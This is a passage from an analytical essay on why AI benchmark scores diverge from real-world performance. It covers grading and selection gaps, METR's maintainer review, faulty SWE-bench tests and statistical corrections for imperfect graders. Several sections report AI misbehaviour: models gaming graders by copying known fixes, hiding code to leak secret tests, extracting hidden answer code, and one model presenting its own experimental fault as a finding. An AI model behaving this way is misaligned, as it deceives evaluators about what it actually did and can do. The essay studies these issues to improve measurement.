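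### Training favours the same tasks

Developers also need checkable tasks for reinforcement learning. Willison (2025) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who says a task used in this training must be possible to restart, easy to attempt many times, and possible to reward. Benchmark tasks need nearly the same properties, so models may be better at the kind of task that benchmarks contain.

Wei goes further in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* and proposes that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. This is a rule of thumb, not a measured relationship. According to METR, anything a program can grade can become a training environment, so a benchmark that didn't overstate real-world performance at all would have to be more realistic than the environments labs train on, which is hard to achieve. Training in these environments should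 raise success on benchmark tasks faster than on other tasks, which would widen the selection gap in the identity.

The speedup Epoch AI found on three metrics weighted towards programming and mathematics is suggestive evidence for this. On those metrics, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, have improved two to three times as fast as other models. More reinforcement learning is one possible cause, but developers also began to let models use more computing power per answer at about the same time. Epoch cautioned that progress on harder-to-verify tasks may not have sped up as much, but it had no measure built from such tasks, so this remains untested.

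A fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, even though a program grades it too. Epoch suggests this may be because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a setup that developers haven't focused on in training. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. If the training explanation is right, checkable tasks are easy to train on, but developers haven't necessarily trained on all of them. The results of *Agents' Last Exam* also fit this explanation. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 averaged below 25% on its education tasks and roughly 55% to 85% in the fields with the highest scores, which included computational mathematics. Sun and colleagues think part of the reason is that training covers work close to coding far more heavily than specialised professional work.

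Training on checkable tasks may also help with other work. Wang and colleagues note that people use software in many fields, so a model that gets better at programming may become more useful in all of them. METR has found similar exponential trends in several domains, although the levels differ widely. But programs can also grade mathematics and much computer use, so similar trends there don't show that the gains extend to uncheckable work.

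### Why a benchmark can also be too hard

Benchmark developers prefer tasks that models fail, which makes scores too low. METR says that, like most developers, it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years.

Task selection can affect scores a lot. Sun and colleagues tested OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, on the 105 or so of their tasks that need only a command line. It passed 23% of them. The same agent scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, an established set of about 100 command-line tasks. Programs grade both sets, so checkability can't explain the difference. Sun and colleagues wanted longer and harder tasks, so 23% would be much too low an estimate for a user whose command-line work is mostly routine.

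Selecting difficult tasks also raises the share of faulty ones. Suppose a builder has 1,000 candidate tasks, and 50 of them have tests that reject every correct solution. A model correctly solves 80% of the sound tasks and 80% of the faulty ones, so it gets credit for 760 of the 950 sound tasks and none of the faulty ones. If the builder keeps only the tasks on which the model was marked wrong, 240 remain, and the share of faulty tasks rises from 5% to 21%. The model scores zero on this set, and a later model that solved every task would score 79%.

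Flawed tests may have limited scores on SWE-bench Verified near the end of its use. OpenAI's audit found flawed tests affecting about 16% of the benchmark. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a model that fixed every issue would score at most 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. Tests can also enforce requirements that matter less to the user. In an orchestral task from *Agents' Last Exam*, a model exported a music file, but the evaluators couldn't confirm that it had also delivered the printed score and a screenshot. The model got zero, and nobody compared its music with the original.

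Some faults can raise scores instead of lowering them. OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, the intended successor to SWE-bench Verified, were broken. Many had tests that required details missing from the instructions, but others had tests so incomplete that a partial fix could pass.

A benchmark may understate ability when it is new, because its builders chose tasks that models fail, and overstate it later, once developers have trained on similar tasks or models have found shortcuts. According to The Decoder, top scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some models had copied the correct solution from a project's history, and in June the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced the benchmark in its coding index.

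Training on checkable tasks raises scores relative to real ability, while selecting for difficulty and using overly strict tests lower them. Evaluators can't tell from a benchmark's design which effect is larger, so they have to find the direction of the bias by testing the same model on work that a program can't check.

METR made a small attempt at this in its 2025 paper. It took five recent issues from its own repository, without requiring that a program be able to check the results, and split one in two to make six tasks. The repository's maintainers then scored the models' solutions by hand. OpenAI's o1, the strongest model on the easiest issue, averaged above 0.8 out of 1 on two of the tasks and zero on the other four. METR concluded that the results were not inconsistent with predictions from its automatically graded tasks, provided it measured each issue's length by the time outside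 contractors needed. But with only five issues, METR could easily have missed a large gap in either direction.

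## When the automated grader and the expert disagree

The grading gap is easier to measure than the selection gap because an evaluator can ask experts to judge work that the automated grader has already marked. METR has done this twice with code, and its figures make a good worked example for methods that medical statisticians developed to combine many cheap test results with a few more reliable ones.

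### METR's maintainer study

For the larger study, published in March 2026, METR recruited four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. Their projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. Models passed those issues at close to the same rate as the full benchmark, so the sample doesn't seem unusually easy or hard.

The patches came from five models that Epoch AI had already run on the benchmark: GPT-5 and four versions of Claude, the latest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers reviewed 296 of these patches, most of which had passed the benchmark's tests. METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project in its historical state, and maintainers reviewed it on GitHub, much as they would in normal work. They accepted the patch or requested changes and gave the main reason. METR did not tell them whether a person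 or a model had written the patch.

Experts aren't perfectly consistent, so METR mixed in 47 patches that people had written and the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. On average they rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections were probably over minor issues. To adjust for this inconsistency, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with an acceptance rate of 34% would get an adjusted rate of 50%.

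After the adjustment, acceptance rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated grader's pass rates, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The unadjusted difference, which is the grading gap defined earlier, was 34.9 points. According to METR, maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so some of the variation may reflect how strict those reviewers were.

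The gap looks even larger when expressed as a time horizon. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes according to the tests and about 8 minutes according to the maintainers. METR had to extrapolate these figures because the benchmark's tasks don't vary much in length, so the exact ratio isn't reliable. But a large difference is plausible, because if success falls slowly as tasks get longer, even a modest drop in the success rate shortens the 50% horizon a lot.

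Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the issue, and others broke something else. Many were rejected only for poor code quality, such as ignoring the project's conventions. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of patches that passed the tests went up, but the share that maintainers accepted barely changed. The main change was from patches that failed the tests to patches that worked but were badly written. This is real progress, but less than one would infer from the rise in the benchmark score.

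### Is the gap growing?

If the gap stayed the same from year to year, benchmarks would overstate what models can do but would still give the right rate of improvement. METR found that adjusted acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than pass rates, with a standard error of 5.5 points, so the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level. The difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR kept only models that had been the best available at release. For scikit-learn, acceptance rates rose faster than pass rates. METR calls the evidence that acceptance rates rise more slowly weak, which seems right.

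A growing gap also wouldn't necessarily mean that the grader had become less reliable. Suppose maintainers always accept half of the patches that pass. If the pass rate rises from 40% to 80%, the acceptance rate rises from 20% to 40%, and the gap grows from 20 to 40 points even though a passing patch is just as likely to be accepted as before. Evaluators who want to know whether models are learning to satisfy tests without doing better work should look at the acceptance rate among passing patches as well as the gap.

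### Caveats, and the pilot that came before

METR does not conclude that the models could not write mergeable patches. The models had one attempt each and no feedback, and METR thinks better prompts could also fix many of the code quality problems. The study measured how misleading it is to read a benchmark score as a merge rate.

The conditions of the review could have affected the results in either direction. The maintainers couldn't run their projects' usual automatic checks, so METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests, which may have made them more lenient. METR also asked them not to count missing tests against a patch, which helped the models. But the maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches, since their projects had merged them. If that made them more likely to accept those patches, the 68% baseline is too high and the models' adjusted rates are too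 low.

The models are also old, and METR used runs from before February 2026, when Epoch AI made a major upgrade to the software it uses to run models on the benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports that the upgrade raised scores significantly. METR guesses that the older software lowered pass rates and acceptance rates about equally, but nobody has checked.

METR's August 2025 pilot, *Research Update*, found a more extreme result on a much smaller sample. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The issues had taken the maintainers an average of 1.3 hours. The model passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its patches by hand and found none that a maintainer could merge without further work.

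Only four of the 15 patches had passed the tests, and a model whose passing patches were good half the time would still have about a 6% chance of producing four bad ones in a row. The flaws in those four are more informative. One patch didn't correctly implement what the issue asked for, all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had inadequate documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch mergeable, about a third of the time the original work took, so a patch that fails review can still save time.

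The two studies aren't directly comparable. The pilot counted missing tests against the model, while reviewers in the later study were told to ignore them. The pilot's issues were also much bigger, with human solutions that changed over 500 lines of code on average, compared with about 17 in the later study. METR noted that it had chosen issues with good tests, which may be more clearly defined than most. If so, the pilot could understate how much trouble models have with ordinary issues.

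### Tests that reject good patches

In the cases so far, the grader has been too lenient. The evidence that it can be too strict comes mainly from the audit that led OpenAI to give up SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. The audit covered the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

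In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required details that a good solution didn't need. For example, the tests for one issue in the pylint project import a function called `get_annotation`. That name doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct patch fails if its function has a different name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the issue didn't describe. One such problem came from a patch that fixed three separate issues in the sympy project. The model was given the description of only one, but had to pass the tests for all three.

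A model can pass tests like these if it has seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only` that wasn't in the description, and the model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added the parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test whether three models from different developers could recall the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some problems. So a higher score near the top of the scale could mean only that a model had seen more of the answers.

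OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents and human engineers both looked for faults. They disagreed most about tests that were too lenient, which the engineers picked as the main fault in 9.4% of tasks and the agent-assisted review in only 4.1%. So an audit that relies on AI may miss some of the faults that inflate scores. VentureBeat reports that Datacurve, which has a competing benchmark, also audited SWE-bench Pro and found the grader's verdict wrong in about a third of the attempts it reviewed.

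### When a model gets round the grader

Sometimes a model passes by exploiting the test instead of doing the task, and the evaluator has to decide how to score it. METR (2026) faced this decision in June, when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions included hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had evaluated using the same software.

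The estimated horizon depended almost entirely on what METR did with those attempts.

| How to score cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, which is METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Excluding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the interval runs up to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals.

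How to score an attempt that cheats depends on the claim being made. An employer who needs the work done as specified should count cheating as failure. The choice is harder for a researcher who wants to know what the model could do if it tried honestly, because an attempt that cheats gives little evidence either way. For that purpose, counting cheating as failure, as METR usually does, is correct only if the model would have failed every one of those tasks, and counting it as success is correct only if the model would have passed them all. Cheating that goes unnoticed counts as success under any rule.

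### Combining the grader's marks with expert checks

Experts rarely have time to judge everything, and they usually check more of the passes than the failures, which causes verification bias. Begg and Greenes's correction from medicine works here too. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a method that splits patients by test result, then uses the proportion of checked patients in each group who have the disease to estimate how many unchecked patients in that group have it.

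For a benchmark, this amounts to a weighted sum:

P(good) = P(pass)·P(good | pass) + P(fail)·P(good | fail).

"Good" means that the expert would accept the work, so P(good | pass) is the share of passing work that the expert would accept. The automated grader has marked everything, so its results give the weights, P(pass) and P(fail). The expert only needs to check enough work to estimate P(good | pass) and P(good | fail).

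Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks and the automated grader passes 60. Maintainers review all 60 and accept 30, so P(good | pass) is 50%. METR's study gives a rough figure for the failures. Its main analysis assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests, but it also had them look at 31 such patches, covering 27 issues. On one of the 27 issues, the grader had failed a good patch. Using 1/27, or 3.7%, for P(good | fail) gives

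P(good) = 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.037 = 0.315.

Experts would accept about 31.5% of the work, so the grading gap is 28.5 points. If the 27 checks had come from this model's 40 failures, an evaluator who pooled all the checked patches without weighting them would get 31 good ones out of 87, or 36%. That is too high because passing patches make up 69% of the checked work but only 60% of all the work.

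One case out of 27 is very little evidence. An exact 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from 0.1% to 19%. With those values, the formula puts the share of good work between 30.0% and 37.6%. If the maintainers had found two wrongly failed patches instead of one, the estimate would have been 33.0%.

The grader's sensitivity, the share of good patches that it passes, is even less certain. It is 95% (0.300/0.315) at the central estimate, but only 80% at the upper end of the interval. This is a known weakness of the usual corrections. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, a simulation study, found that they perform poorly when there are few false negatives, meaning ill patients whom the test missed. The equivalent here is good patches that fail the tests.

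The share of failing patches that maintainers would accept probably also differs between models. Weak models fail many tasks because their patches are bad, but strong models solve most of the fair tasks, so flawed tests account for a larger share of their failures. Suppose a model passes 80 out of 100 tasks, and maintainers would accept half of the passing patches and 8 of the 20 failing ones. The true acceptance rate is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 48%. An evaluator who used METR's 3.7% for the failures would get 41%. METR pooled its estimate across models because it had too few cases to estimate a rate for each, and OpenAI's audit suggests that pooling could matter a lot for newer models.

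### When the experts are inconsistent

The maintainers would accept 31.5% of the AI patches, but they also rejected about a third of the human patches that their projects had merged. If those human patches were good, the maintainers must be rejecting some good AI patches too. Rogan and Gladen's formula corrects for this kind of imperfect judge.

Let Se be the judge's sensitivity, which is now the chance that a maintainer accepts a good patch, and let Sp be the specificity, the chance that a maintainer rejects a bad one. If θ is the true share of good patches, the maintainers will accept a share

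observed = θ·Se + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp).

The first term is the good patches they accept and the second is the bad ones they let through. Solving for θ gives

θ = (observed + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

METR's human patches give an estimate of 0.68 for Se. The study has no estimate of Sp because it had no patches known to be bad. METR divides by 68%, which is the special case where Sp = 1, meaning maintainers never accept a bad patch. In the example, that gives 0.315/0.68, or 46%.

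| Specificity of the maintainers | Calculation | Share of good patches |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.315 / 0.68 | 46% |
| 0.95 | 0.265 / 0.63 | 42% |
| 0.90 | 0.215 / 0.58 | 37% |

If specificity were about 0.85, the correction would have no effect, because the maintainers would wrongly accept as many patches as they wrongly rejected. Given the 68% baseline, METR's adjustment is therefore the most favorable to the models that this formula allows. An evaluator could estimate specificity by including patches with known faults in the review.

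The baseline is uncertain too. It comes from 47 patches, and a 95% confidence interval for it runs from about 54% to 80%. Assuming a specificity of 1, the example's 46% could be anywhere from 39% to 58%. METR says its published confidence intervals leave out this uncertainty.

Whether to make the correction depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone asking how often a maintainer would accept the model's first attempt should use 31.5% and compare it with 68% for the human patches. The corrected figure estimates how many of the model's patches are as good as the ones the projects merged.

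### Correcting a model that acts as the grader

Evaluators can't grade an essay or a piece of legal advice with fixed tests, so they often use a language model instead. This makes grading cheap, but the model's errors are harder to predict than those of fixed tests. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) notes that researchers commonly report the raw scores with no correction or confidence interval.

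The same grader can overrate one model and underrate another. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives the example of a grader with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. If half of a model's answers are good, this grader will pass 60% of the total. If 90% are good, it will pass 84%. The grader overstates the accuracy of any model below 75% and understates it for any model above that.

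One correction, **prediction-powered inference**, doesn't require estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023. The grader marks a large set of answers, and experts check a smaller random sample that the grader has also marked. The estimate is

θ = (average grade on the large set) − (average of grade minus expert verdict on the checked sample),

where a pass or an acceptance counts as 1 and a failure or a rejection as 0. In other words, the evaluator measures how far the grader is off on the checked sample and subtracts that from its overall score.

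Suppose a model grader passes 70% of 1,000 answers. Experts check another 100, with these results:

| | Experts accept | Experts reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 54 | 18 | 72 |
| Grader fails | 4 | 24 | 28 |
| Total | 58 | 42 | 100 |

In the checked sample, the grader passed 72% and the experts accepted 58%, so the grader's pass rate was 14 points too high. The corrected estimate is 70 − 14 = 56%. The same data can also go into the weighted sum or the Rogan–Gladen formula. The table gives all the estimates with approximate 95% margins of error.

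| Method | Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's marks alone | 70% | ±3 points |
| Experts' 100 verdicts alone | 58% | ±10 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 56% | ±9 points |
| Weighted sum | 57% | ±8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 54% | ±16 points |

The estimate based on the grader's marks alone has the smallest margin of error, but it is the only one that is clearly wrong. Having the grader mark another 10,000 answers would shrink the margin further without bringing the estimate closer to the truth. This grader makes so many mistakes that its 1,000 extra marks add surprisingly little to the experts' 100 verdicts in the corrected estimates.

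In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that, in large samples, no standard estimator is more precise than averaging P(good | grade) over all the answers, which is the same calculation as the weighted sum. PPI++, a refined version of prediction-powered inference, is equally precise for pass-or-fail grades. It scales the correction according to how informative the grader is. If the grader is no better than chance, PPI++ uses only the experts' verdicts.

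Rogan–Gladen does badly with weak graders because it divides by Se + Sp − 1, known as Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. In the example J is 0.50, so the formula doubles any random error in the numerator. Chen and colleagues also compared the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. They used 10% of the votes, about 40 to 50 per comparison, to correct a model grader. The 90% confidence intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, but 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen, which makes the Rogan–Gladen intervals nearly useless.

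Sometimes it is better to use human verdicts alone than to add a model grader. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* compared correcting a grader's scores with the Rogan–Gladen estimator to averaging the same number of human verdicts. On Chatbot Arena, the human verdicts alone gave a more precise estimate than any of the seven graders. The best grader, Claude Opus 4.6, was nearly as precise, and on an easier benchmark a much weaker model was good enough to be worth using.

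With very few expert verdicts, estimates of the grader's error rates can be far off. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the error rates and the model's failure rate together, but restricts the error rates to a plausible range based on the cases experts checked. This restriction reduces random error but introduces some bias if the range is wrong. The method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods. A version that also grouped answers by the grader's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when expert verdicts were scarcest.

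### Using one model's checks to correct another's score

Evaluators often test new models, so they would like to check a grader once and reuse the result, but the methods then give very different estimates. Suppose the grader in the example passes 90% of a stronger model's answers, and the evaluator corrects that score with the 100 checks from the first model. Prediction-powered inference gives 90 − 14 = 76%, the weighted sum gives 69%, and Rogan–Gladen gives 94%.

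The weighted sum assumes that an answer the grader passes is equally likely to be good whichever model produced it. That is usually false, because a better model produces fewer bad answers for the grader to pass by mistake. Rogan–Gladen assumes only that the grader's accuracy on good answers is the same for both models, and so is its accuracy on bad answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends Rogan–Gladen for this reason, despite its lower precision.

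But graders don't always treat models alike. Fiedler tested this with biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark whose correct answers are known. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw marks of one grader, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Rogan–Gladen with shared checks widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The grader's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's, so it could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from wrong ones. PPI++ with separate checks for each model got the direction right but overstated Gemma's lead, at about 15 points.

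Shared checks can also mislead when the grader seems to treat both models similarly. On mathematics questions, the two models' true accuracies differed by 0.3 points, and the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance. The Rogan–Gladen correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, again with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler recommends reporting the grader's sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with confidence intervals, and making a weaker claim when these values look bad. Switching to the correction with the most attractive result does not solve the problem.

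### Which cases the experts check

All these corrections depend on how the evaluator chooses the work that experts check. For the weighted sum, the choice must be random among work with the same grade:

P(good | grade, checked) = P(good | grade, not checked).

An evaluator can check every pass but only a tenth of the failures, as long as those failures are chosen in a way unrelated to their quality.

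Neither METR's check of failing patches nor OpenAI's audit meets this condition. METR's 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check, not a random sample, so the confidence interval for 1/27 doesn't cover all the uncertainty. OpenAI audited problems that o3 kept failing, so the 59.4% it found is not an estimate of how often a typical failure is wrong. Less deliberate choices can also bias an estimate. If busy experts skip long patches, and long patches tend to be worse, the estimate will be too high.

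The remedy is to account for why cases were chosen for checking. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, a study of breast cancer diagnosis, describes a version of Begg and Greenes's method that does this. Doctors decide whether to examine a patient's tissue partly from scans and other clinical information, so the method compares patients who are alike in those respects as well as in their test result. An evaluator could likewise divide patches into short and long ones, check some of each at random, and calculate the weighted sum for each group before combining the results. An evaluator who deliberately checks some kinds of work more often can also correct for this by recording each patch's chance of being selected. A checked patch that had a one-in-ten chance should count ten times.

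Basic prediction-powered inference has a stricter condition, which is that the checked sample must have the same mix of passes and failures as the rest. If the experts in the earlier example had checked equal numbers of passes and failures, the grader would have appeared to overstate the pass rate by only 5 points instead of 14, and the estimate would have been 65% instead of 56%. The weighted sum would still have been 57%, because it handles passes and failures separately.

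If experts review nothing in one group, no formula can correct for the missing reviews. In the example with 100 coding tasks, suppose the maintainers had reviewed the 60 passing patches and none of the 40 failures. The overall acceptance rate could then be anywhere from 30%, if they would have rejected all the failures, to 70%, if they would have accepted them all.

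## How models do on work that only people can grade

Expert checks can correct a score for the tasks in a benchmark. To estimate the selection gap, an evaluator also needs to know how often models succeed on tasks the benchmark leaves out. That means giving models such tasks and having people judge the results. METR, Epoch AI and the Remote Labor Index, which uses a set of freelance projects, have all done this.

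Models may score low on work that only people can grade because the answers can't be checked automatically, or because the tasks are longer, depend on more background knowledge, or have a higher pass mark. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of short tasks and 40% of long ones, whether or not a program can grade them. If 80% of the tasks in an automatically graded benchmark are short, the model scores 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 40 = 72%. If only 20% of the people-graded tasks are short, it scores 48% on those. Task length alone accounts for the 24-point difference.

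How to correct the selection gap depends on its cause. If the gap exists because uncheckable tasks are longer, an evaluator can give more weight to the benchmark's long tasks. But if models are worse at uncheckable work even when it is equally long, reweighting the checkable tasks won't reveal it.

### Messy tasks with automated graders

In METR's first paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), models did worse on messier tasks but, as mentioned earlier, improved about as fast on them as on the others. Equal rates of improvement have a useful interpretation. If horizons on two kinds of work double at the same rate, the ratio between them stays constant, and one kind of work is always behind the other by the same amount of time:

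delay = doubling time × log₂(ratio of the horizons).

Even a large ratio between horizons on two kinds of work can mean a fairly short delay. If horizons on messy work were a quarter as long as on tidy work and both doubled every four months, models would reach any given horizon on messy work eight months later than on tidy work. In METR's January figures, horizons on visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than on its main tasks, which is a delay of about 21 to 27 months at the same doubling time.

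If work that needs human judgement followed the same pattern, benchmarks would be a good early guide to it. The messiness analysis can't show whether such work does, because programs graded all of its tasks. It does suggest that a model's score can fall for reasons other than a task being hard to check.

*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* describes an attempt to identify those reasons while controlling for task length. For each task, the analyst calculated a residual, the difference between a model's actual success rate and the rate its time-horizon curve predicts. If the curve predicts 60% on a two-hour task and the model succeeds in 35% of its attempts, the residual is −25 points. The analyst averaged the residuals of four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, and compared the averages with ratings of each task on several factors. The first results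 looked "unpromising", even for the three factors the analyst had picked in advance as the best candidates. So it may be hard to correct a score using only descriptions of the missing tasks.

Residuals also depend on the accuracy of the curve used to predict success. Fithian found that difficulty for AI barely rises as human time goes from 2 to 30 minutes. A curve that falls steadily over that range will tend to predict too much success on the shortest of those tasks and too little on the longest. Messy tasks will then look harder for their length than they are if most of them are near the short end, and easier if most are near the long end.

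### METR's judgement tasks

In November 2026 METR published results on both checkable tasks and tasks that need judgement. On the checkable tasks, Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. These models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation.

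The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The growth rate could also be biased if the people who attempted the harder tasks were more skilled, because those tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test this.

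The judgement tasks were relevant to automating AI research. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. In another, models scored philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that the models did worse than people at scoring the arguments, and that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. But it also reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

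These two statements about the evaluations are hard to reconcile. The bar may be lower than what METR would want for its own work, or the statements may refer to different models. Either way, the ratings improved over the year, which fits Kinniment and colleagues' finding that models are getting better at hard-to-score tasks too. The rate of improvement is much harder to estimate, because "clearly below" and "borderline above" don't show how large the improvement was, so nobody can calculate a doubling time from them. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on this kind of work to remain difficult to establish.

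Models may have done poorly at designing evaluations partly because they lacked context that METR's researchers have, such as which evaluations METR already has and which earlier ideas failed. The researchers' standard is also demanding, since a competent evaluation can still be of no use to a specialist organisation. To test this explanation, METR could give the same brief to capable outsiders and have its staff score all the designs without knowing who wrote them. If the outsiders also rarely produced anything useful, the models' failure would be weak evidence about their ability to do work that only people can grade.

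Context should matter less for scoring philosophical arguments, because most of what a reader needs is in the argument. This makes the result better evidence that models lag at judgement itself. But if the "right" scores came from philosophers, and the people compared with the models had similar training, shared opinions would raise the human results. It would help to know how well the models agree with a second group of philosophers from a different tradition, and how well the two groups agree with each other.

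### Epoch AI's own work

In October 2026, Hong and colleagues tested models on 11 tasks from Epoch AI's own work in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, each of the six models received about as much context as a new hire, and its own workspace and Google account. Each model had one attempt per task and no human help.

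Epoch scored the work with a rubric listing the requirements it would apply to an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average, 65%. In November, Hong (2026) reported results for newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%.

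These averages aren't comparable with a benchmark's pass rate, because the rubric gives partial credit. On SWE-bench Verified, a patch that passes nine tests out of ten counts as a failure. If an Epoch task had ten requirements and a model had an independent 82% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all ten only 14% of the time. Real requirements aren't independent, and some are much harder than others. Hong and colleagues suggest that models may be earning points on the easier ones. For example, models proposed promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

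The alternative is to count only the tasks on which a model fully met the standard, and every model then scores zero. That result is uncertain because there were only 11 tasks. A model that could meet the standard on a fifth of such tasks would still have about a 9% chance of failing all 11.

Results clearly also depend on how high the pass mark is. In the November test, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor did. That would have been a success for a client who only needed contractor-level work.

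The best evidence about judgement in Epoch's results is that the leading models did better on well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work, such as designing informative experiments and interpreting results. All the tasks came from one organisation and all the models worked under the same conditions, which rules out some other explanations. But the open-ended tasks could also be longer or have stricter rubrics. Epoch could check by having new employees do the same 11 tasks alone and grading their work in the same way. If the employees did equally well on both types of task, length and strictness would be much less likely to explain the difference in the models' results.

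Some of the mistakes don't fit neatly into either category. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit for the models it was testing so low that 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. A program could easily have counted the empty answers, but it was harder to realise that they were a fault in the experiment. Fable 5.1's mistake was more purely one of judgement. It had many examples of Epoch's style to work from, but it put so much information in its chart that the chart was hard to read.

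In November, Hong found that models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Replacing Epoch's human graders with a model would make the test cheaper, but a model with this preference might miss the difference in quality that the test is meant to detect.

Dropping the basic chart-making task also biases Epoch's averages downwards. If Epoch had kept it as a twelfth task and Fable 5.1 had received full marks, the model's October average would have been about 68% instead of 65%. The effect on an estimate for all of Epoch's work could be larger. If a third of the requests were for basic charts and the rest were like the 11 tasks, the average would be about 77%. An evaluator who keeps removing tasks that models have mastered may see the average stay flat while models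 take over more of the work. Evaluators can avoid this by keeping the old tasks in the average and reporting the hard ones separately.

### Two models with the same index score

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index but were 17 points apart on Epoch's own work, so no single discount applied to the index could be right for both.

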